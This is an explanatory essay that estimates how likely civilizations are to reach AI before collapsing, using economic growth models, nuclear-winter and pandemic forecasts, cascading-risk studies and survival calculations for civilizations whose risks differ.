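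Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example starts in 1949, about when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible. The risk of an existential catastrophe reaches 0.1% a year in 2024, peaks 25 years later at just under 0.2%, and then declines slowly, in the long run by about 0.4% a year. A civilization on this path in 2024 would have a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present risk to match an often-cited figure from Stern in 2007 and chose the date of the peak partly to make the graph clear, so the example is not evidence for that level of risk or that date.

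Most of the losses in the example come after the first century, when AI may already have arrived. The formula for a growing risk implies that 93% of civilizations survive the hundred years from 1949. If collapses of all kinds were four times as common as existential catastrophes, 74% would still survive that period.

Risk eventually falls only if doubling consumption more than halves the value people place on one further unit. Otherwise the planner never spends enough on safety, and a catastrophe comes sooner or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a figure from the middle of the range in the economics literature, at which doubling consumption cuts that value by about 65%. A civilization that did not meet this condition could still reach AI first, because the condition concerns only whether it survives forever.

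The assumption that β exceeds α is less secure. It means that a society can use its new wealth to cut the risk without consuming less than before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if β did not exceed α, a civilization could avoid catastrophe only by letting its consumption shrink towards zero. Although this is a reason to hope the assumption is true, it is not evidence that it is.

Progress in safety must also be reasonably balanced with progress in dangerous technology. In another of their examples, safety improves on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, which cuts the chance of long-term survival to zero.

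### When rivals set the policy

Carl Shulman objected to an early draft, in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that the model has one planner while Earth has nearly 200 governments. A state that fears conquest may spend on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Wealth makes its citizens value their lives more, but it also gives them more to lose to an invader and pays for more weapons.

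The example gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose rivalry stopped every government from ever giving up consumption for safety, so that x stayed at 1 and the risk kept growing by 2% a year. Only 17% of civilizations would then last 250 years from 1949, compared with at least 71% with the planner in charge. The two cases don't differ over the first hundred years, because the planner wouldn't have started buying safety yet. Shulman's objection is therefore serious for a civilization that takes centuries to get from the bomb to AI, but matters much less for one that takes a few decades.

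Current spending suggests that the world does not act much like the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or about a millionth of world output. They think the true figure is much higher, since it should include the cost of regulation and of precautions taken mainly for other reasons. Even so, they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion about growth.

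The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, attributes the problem to the fact that survival is a global public good. When one country makes its laboratories safer, every other country benefits without paying, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act. Companies keep much of the profit from making a technology more powerful but share the benefit of making it safer with their rivals. Danger can therefore grow faster than defence even as the world gets steadily richer.

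### Learning, wealth and age

Some evidence suggests that richer societies spend more on safety. Clancy lists several signs of a "pivot to safety" in rich countries: health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970, and spending on alternative energy research has increased. But much of this protects the people who pay for it, as when a patient buys a better heart drug, whereas a country that gives up a weapon shares the benefit with everyone. So the trend is good evidence that wealth changes what people want, but weaker evidence that it makes a collapse less likely.

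Societies have a mixed record of learning from disasters. Leigh notes that SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika were all warnings before covid-19, yet in early 2020 many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and tests. A civilization can learn only from disasters it survives, so if disasters just short of collapse are rare, it may get few lessons before a terminal collapse.

Lindy's law holds that the expected remaining life of something like a technology grows in proportion to its age, so a method that has worked for a century will probably outlast one that has worked for a decade. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, applied it to detectable emissions from other planets, such as radio signals. They expect that many species will never sustain emissions for long, because doing so takes a great deal of energy. Species that have kept transmitting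 for a long time have presumably solved this problem and can continue.

They give a lifetime of L years a weight proportional to 1/L^a, so a higher a makes short lifetimes more common. If a is above 1, the yearly risk at age L is roughly (a − 1) / L. With a = 2, the risk is 1.2% at age 81 and 0.4% at age 250. The table uses their limits on lifetimes, from one year to a billion years, and treats the emissions as civilizations.

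| Exponent | Share that last 250 years | Share of those aged 81 that reach 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 10% |

Under Lindy's law, risk falls with age and so must begin high, which gives new civilizations worse prospects than old ones. For half of civilizations to last 250 years from the start, the law's exponent would have to be no more than about 1.1. Balbi and Grimaldi find that the usual form of the law, in which the average remaining life is proportional to age, needs an exponent above 2. At an exponent of 3, 95% of emissions end within about four and a half years. That is believable for transmitters, which people switch off for many reasons, but hardly for industrial societies.

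Average risk can also fall even if no individual civilization becomes safer. In the earlier mixed population, where half of civilizations faced a risk of 0.05% a year and half faced 1%, the average risk among survivors falls from 0.525% to 0.13% after 250 years because most of the fragile civilizations have collapsed. Risk can also rise with age. The risk that a premodern state would end rose over its first two centuries.

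### Weapons, biology and disasters

The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen by more than 80%, from about 70,000 at the peak in 1986 to roughly 12,000 now. The number of warheads mainly affects how much damage a war would do, and 12,000 are still enough for a catastrophic one. The chance of a war depends more on which states hold the weapons and how they get on. The number of nuclear-armed states has grown from one in 1945 to nine, and China has more than doubled its arsenal in the past decade. Nuclear risk is therefore probably lower than at the worst moments of the Cold War, but it hasn't fallen as much as the number of warheads.

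Deaths from natural disasters have fallen much more clearly. In the 1920s, droughts, floods, earthquakes and storms killed about half a million people in an average year. Over the past decade the average has been less than a tenth of that, in a population four times as large, so the risk to each person has dropped by more than 95%. Better forecasts, stronger buildings and food aid all cost money, so this decline is the best evidence that wealth makes people safer. Leigh adds that astronomers have become better at detecting dangerous asteroids. But none of these dangers came from technology, and natural disasters never accounted for much of the risk of collapse over a few centuries.

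Biotechnology is the clearest case of rising risk. Leigh describes how researchers made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had ordered, at a cost of about $100,000 over roughly six months. Biological terrorism has killed few people so far. A search of records from 1970 to 2019 found 33 attacks, which killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injuries came from a 1984 attack in Oregon, when members of a cult contaminated salad bars with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Leigh concludes that attackers have been limited more by ability than by will, and that AI and cheaper DNA synthesis may be giving them that ability.

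Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which Clancy uses, estimated the chance by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100 of a pandemic that would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. If P is the estimated chance by a given date, the cumulative hazard is −ln(1 − P). The yearly chance in each period is the increase in cumulative hazard over that period divided by its length in years.

| Period | Engineered, superforecasters | Engineered, experts | Natural, superforecasters | Natural, experts |
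|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.06% | 0.36% | 0.06% | 0.21% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

Both groups expected the danger from engineered diseases to roughly double after 2030, which is growth of 5% or 6% a year. The experts then expected a steep fall, much as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Part of that fall may come from how people answer questions about distant dates, because the experts' estimates for natural pandemics also rise and then fall, and there is less reason to expect that pattern there, though better vaccines and surveillance could explain a decline in both. The estimates are well above the risk of collapse, since a society can lose 1% of its people and keep its technology, so only the trend is relevant to the argument.

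On this evidence, a steady rise of 2% a year from the first factories describes Earth's risk of collapse poorly. The risk jumped when two states built large nuclear arsenals. Since then, nuclear risk has moved up and down without a clear trend, while biological risk has started to climb. If the forecasts are right, biological risk will peak between 2031 and 2050, when many forecasters expect AI to arrive. A later fall in risk would come too late to help most civilizations on Earth's timetable reach AI. By the experts' figures, a ten-year delay in AI within that period would carry a 3.5% chance of such an engineered pandemic, compared with 1.5% at their rate for the 2020s.

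## How linked and shared risks change the odds

The risks of nuclear war and engineered disease may be linked, because a government reckless enough to start a war may also neglect its laboratories. Suppose that out of 100 civilizations, 20 are heading for a fatal war before they reach AI and 20 for a fatal epidemic. The number that fail is 40 minus the number facing both dangers. If the dangers are independent, four civilizations face both, so 36 fail and 64 survive. If the same 20 civilizations face both, 80 survive, and if none faces both, 60 do.

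A shared cause usually makes risks partly overlap. If half of civilizations are badly governed and face a 35% chance of each of two disasters, while the rest face 5%, each disaster still has an average chance of 20%, and 66% of civilizations avoid both. The overlap is larger when one actor controls several weapons. Sotos suggests that counting only the most dangerous weapon would probably be enough in that case.

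Treating risks as independent is slightly too pessimistic if they have a common cause. The experts' forecasts for nuclear war, engineered pathogens and natural ones gave a 64% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 250 years if the risks are independent, 59% if they never overlap and 76% if they overlap completely. The gap between independent and completely overlapping risks widens with the number of dangers. With ten independent risks of 5% each, 60% of civilizations survive, compared with 95% if all ten always strike together.

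### When one disaster leads to another

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes failures with a common cause from failures that spread. Spreading lowers the odds of survival only if it starts from a disaster that the civilization would otherwise have survived. If a fatal war also causes a fatal epidemic, the epidemic doesn't change the odds, because the war would have ended the civilization anyway. But suppose half of civilizations go through a severe epidemic that they could survive, and in a fifth of those cases the turmoil leads to a fatal war. The chance of a fatal war then rises from 20% to 28%, and the share of civilizations that survive falls from 64% to 58%.

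Overlap between risks is also harmful when a civilization can survive either of two disasters alone but not both. If each disaster strikes 20% of civilizations, the two together destroy 4% of civilizations when they strike independently and 20% when they always strike together.

Even unrelated disasters can coincide, and slow recovery makes this more likely. Suppose two kinds of disaster each have a 1% chance of striking in any year, and a civilization collapses only if one hits while it is still recovering from the other. About two thirds of civilizations would then last 250 years if recovery takes ten years, and about half if it takes twenty.

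*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes how one disaster could trigger another. A civilization cools its warming planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within about five years, so it must keep spraying. If a war or pandemic stops the spraying, temperatures rise by about 2°C a decade just as the survivors are trying to rebuild. Baum and colleagues include human extinction among the plausible worst cases. A less extreme outcome would still make recovery harder. If each attempt has an 8% chance of reaching AI, cutting the chance of recovery after each collapse from 90% to 50% lowers the share of planets that ever reach it from 47% to 15%.

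Some catastrophes are milder in combination than alone. Baum and colleagues point out that a nuclear winter during a period of intense global warming would leave more moderate temperatures. Some precautions, such as storing food, also protect against several dangers at once.

### War followed by famine

The most relevant cascade here is nuclear war followed by famine. Bombs set cities on fire, and the fires send up soot. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can block sunlight for years. The ground cools, rainfall patterns change, and harvests can fail in countries that took no part in the war.

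Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global food insecurity and famine* that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. In the largest war they modelled, 4,400 weapons would kill 360 million people directly, according to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*, and starvation would kill about 14 times as many.

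These totals depend heavily on how much soot is produced. *Extinction of the human species* notes that another team, Reisner and colleagues, predicted less soot and milder effects. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, did no modelling of its own but offers four plausible wars for future studies to model. The largest involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in Xia's. The review found that uncertainty builds up at every stage, from what burns and how high the smoke rises to how markets and governments react.

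Suppose a nuclear war causes a collapse only if four things follow in turn: enough soot reaches the stratosphere, harvests fail worldwide, trade breaks down, and industry stops. If each step has a 90% chance of following the one before, 66% of wars end in collapse, compared with 24% if each has a 70% chance. The nuclear experts' forecasts implied a yearly risk of 0.25% for a war that kills at least ten million people. At that rate, roughly 85% of civilizations would avoid a collapse from nuclear war for a century in the first case, and 94% in the second.

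Trade could carry the damage to places that the soot affected less. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of the research, predicts that disruption would spread through trade as well as the climate. *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure* (Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger, 2025) models how financial losses would spread between trading countries and applies the model to a war between India and Pakistan. These trade links weaken Dick's argument that some region would escape and keep its technology, because chip factories and power stations need parts from abroad. But the National Academies add that global connections could also help with recovery. For example, a country with a good harvest can export food.

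### Do forecasts already include cascades?

Someone who gives an 8% chance that nuclear war will kill a tenth of humanity has presumably included deaths from any famine the war causes. Lowering the odds again to allow for that famine would count it twice.

Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, found evidence of this with lesser dangers. They used 50 global risks, from water shortages to cyber attacks, that more than a thousand experts had rated for the World Economic Forum. From news reports and other records, they worked out which of the 50 were under way in each month from 2000 to 2012. They then fitted a model in which a risk can start by itself or be set off by another, much as a house can catch fire by itself or from a burning house next door.

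The model fitted the record significantly better when it included spreading, in which one risk sets off another. In simulations, an average of 13.8 risks were active at once with spreading, compared with 10.8 without it. Including spreading also cut the estimated rate at which risks began on their own by 60%, because other risks now accounted for many of the starts.

Yet the experts' ratings, treated as ten-year probabilities, fitted almost as well as the best version of the model without spreading between risks. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts are good at judging the total chance of an event but cannot tell how much of it comes from other events. If this also holds for rarer disasters, forecasts of nuclear and biological catastrophe need no further adjustment for cascades. The forecasts could still go out of date quickly, because the total chance of an event changes when a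 linked risk becomes active.

Most of the 50 risks are much less severe than a collapse, and the most persistent were income inequality and government debt. The study is therefore good evidence that problems spread, but weak evidence of how often they bring down a civilization. It does cite one very small collapse, in which the people of Pitcairn and Henderson, two Pacific islands, died out after an environmental disaster on Mangareva, the distant island they traded with.

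### Unequal civilizations

Civilizations probably differ in how much risk they face, and for any given average risk, this variation raises the share that reach AI. If all of them face a 0.5% risk of collapse each year, 29% survive 250 years. If half face 0.1% and half face 0.9%, the average risk is the same but 44% survive.

The gain comes from the shape of the survival curve. Cutting the risk from 0.5% to 0.1% saves 49 civilizations in every hundred, while raising it to 0.9% causes only 18 more to fail, because most would have failed at 0.5% anyway. A curve of this shape is called convex, and the average height of any two points on it is greater than its height midway between them.

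The gamma distribution extends this from two levels of risk to a continuous range. It allows any positive risk and can include a few very high ones. If m is the mean yearly risk and T is the interval, averaging e^(−hT) over the distribution gives the share that survive:

(1 + mT/k)^(−k)

The shape parameter, k, describes how alike the civilizations are. The standard deviation of their risks is m/√k, so a small k means their risks differ widely. As k grows, the formula approaches e^(−mT), the result for identical civilizations. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for an uncertain interval with k steps, because survival depends only on risk multiplied by time, and either can vary.

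| Shape (k) | Standard deviation of risk | Survive 250 years, mean 0.2% | Mean 0.5% | Mean 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical civilizations | 0 | 61% | 29% | 8% |
| 4 | half the mean | 62% | 34% | 14% |
| 1 | equal to the mean | 67% | 44% | 29% |
| 0.25 | twice the mean | 76% | 64% | 55% |

In the bottom row, most civilizations survive even when the mean risk is 1% a year. Half of them face a risk below about 0.17% a year, and a few with very high risks raise the mean.

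This is less encouraging if we reason from Earth, because we don't know whether Earth's risk is close to the mean. If it were close to the median of 0.17%, applying it to every civilization would predict that 65% survive, when the true share is 55%. When risk varies between civilizations, more of them survive than the mean risk would predict, but fewer may survive than the median risk would predict.

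The ten futures that Blanco and colleagues simulated give some idea of the size of the effect. The yearly risk of an outside shock averages 0.105% across them. If each future were a separate civilization, an average of 82% would avoid a shock for 250 years, compared with 77% if all ten faced the average risk. The risks and the spread between them are guesses.

### Unequal people

Differences among people within one civilization have the opposite effect. Sotos notes that if the average chance of an attack per person is fixed, variation around that average lowers the civilization's chance of survival. If a million people had the means to end civilization, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the civilization would have a 37% chance of surviving the year. If one of them were certain to attack and the others never would, the average would be the same, but the civilization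 would have no chance of surviving.

The effects are opposite because a civilization survives only if everyone in it refrains from attacking, so one attacker can destroy it no matter how many others are peaceful. But a civilization that destroys itself doesn't harm those on other planets.

How the risk is spread among people matters only when someone's chance of ending civilization is large. If the million people average one in a billion a year, the civilization has a 78% chance of lasting 250 years whether they share the risk equally or one person carries all of it, at 0.1% a year. The more serious problem is that an estimate based on ordinary scientists could miss the person in Sotos's example who learns the techniques in order to end civilization. One such person would raise the average from one in a billion to about one in a million.

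### A danger common to every civilization

A risk of 0.1% a year gives a civilization a 78% chance of surviving 250 years. If many civilizations each face that risk independently, almost exactly 78% of them will survive. But the 78% could instead describe our uncertainty about a single fact, such as whether nature allows some easily found technology that destroys everyone who finds it. In that case, there is a 78% chance that all civilizations survive and a 22% chance that none do.

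In that case, the claim that most civilizations reach AI has a 78% chance of being true everywhere and a 22% chance of being false everywhere, so we no longer know that a majority reach it.

The two levels of risk used earlier, 0.1% and 0.9% a year, show how much depends on this distinction:

| What we believe about the yearly risk | Share that survive 250 years | Do most survive? |
|---|---|---|
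| Half of civilizations face 0.1% and half face 0.9% | 44% | No |
| All face the same risk, equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9% | 78% or 11% | 50% chance |

The expected share is 44% in both rows. So an expected share below one half doesn't mean that most civilizations probably fail. For example, if there is a 60% chance that 60% of civilizations survive and a 40% chance that only 10% do, the expected share is 40%, even though most civilizations probably survive.

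How far civilizations share a danger depends partly on the science behind it. Nuclear physics is the same everywhere, so if bombs need a large industrial effort on Earth, they probably do elsewhere. Planets may still differ somewhat, since a younger planet's uranium could contain more of the isotope that bombs need, which decays faster than the common one.

Biology could differ more between civilizations, but Cooper, whose model of bioterrorism Sotos generalized, gave a reason to expect a common danger. Cooper applied a theorem by the computer scientist Fred Cohen to living cells and concluded that no medical treatment could stop every possible self-replicating invader. Sotos is not sure that the theorem strictly applies. Even if it does, it shows only that some attack would get past any given defence, and that attack might be too hard to find or too mild to end a civilization.

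The distinction also affects what we could learn from our own survival. If humanity survived a danger that was the same everywhere, that would be evidence about every planet, although it is disputed whether survivors can count their own survival as evidence. We would learn much less about other planets if the danger varied from one to the next.

### Rivalry and the pace of computing

Rivalry between states may raise a civilization's risk of collapse and also speed up its progress in computing. The table shows the combined effect on a civilization that would otherwise face a 0.5% risk each year for the century between building nuclear weapons and reaching AI.

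| Yearly risk | AI after 100 years | After 75 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no increase) | 61% | 69% | 78% |
| 1% (doubled) | 37% | 47% | 61% |
| 2% (quadrupled) | 14% | 22% | 37% |

Computing in the 1940s gives mixed evidence that rivalry speeds up technological progress. The US Army paid for ENIAC because it needed artillery firing tables. By early 1944, British codebreakers had a working electronic machine, Colossus, for attacking German teleprinter ciphers. Without the war, neither government would have had the same reason to pay for these machines so soon.

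The war also held computing back. John Atanasoff stopped work on an electronic computer at Iowa State College in 1942 and left for war research. Konrad Zuse had a programmable computer running in Berlin in 1941, and Allied bombing destroyed it two years later. Britain kept Colossus secret until the 1970s, so most later designers could not learn from it.

The war also brought the bomb forward. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, roughly 4,000 times the half a million dollars it spent on the ENIAC computer. If rivalry hastens the bomb and AI equally, the dangerous period between them starts and ends sooner but is no shorter. If it hastened the bomb by ten years and AI by only five, the period would be five years longer, and a 1% yearly risk of collapse would stop about 5% of the civilizations that would otherwise have reached AI. Nobody knows when either invention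 would have come without the war, but the spending suggests the war did more to hasten the bomb.

A link between risk and speed could raise the share of civilizations that reach AI if it only determines which ones are fast, not how many. Suppose half of civilizations face a 0.2% risk of collapse each year and half face 1%, while half need 50 years to reach AI and half need 150. If risk and speed are unrelated, 62% reach AI. If the dangerous civilizations are the fast ones, 67% do, because the dangerous ones spend less time at risk. If the dangerous ones are slow, the share falls to 56%.

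Rapid progress can increase rivalry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that an explosion of new technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. A leading power might go to war with a rival to avoid being overtaken. A state with an effective missile defence could attack without fearing retaliation. But some new technologies, such as ultraviolet lamps that reduce the spread of disease indoors, could protect people.

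If AI research itself drives that explosion, the extra danger may come just before AI arrives. A risk of 3% a year for ten years would stop 26% of the civilizations that got that far from reaching AI. Racing to AI in half the time would reduce this to 14%, but only if the yearly risk stayed at 3%.
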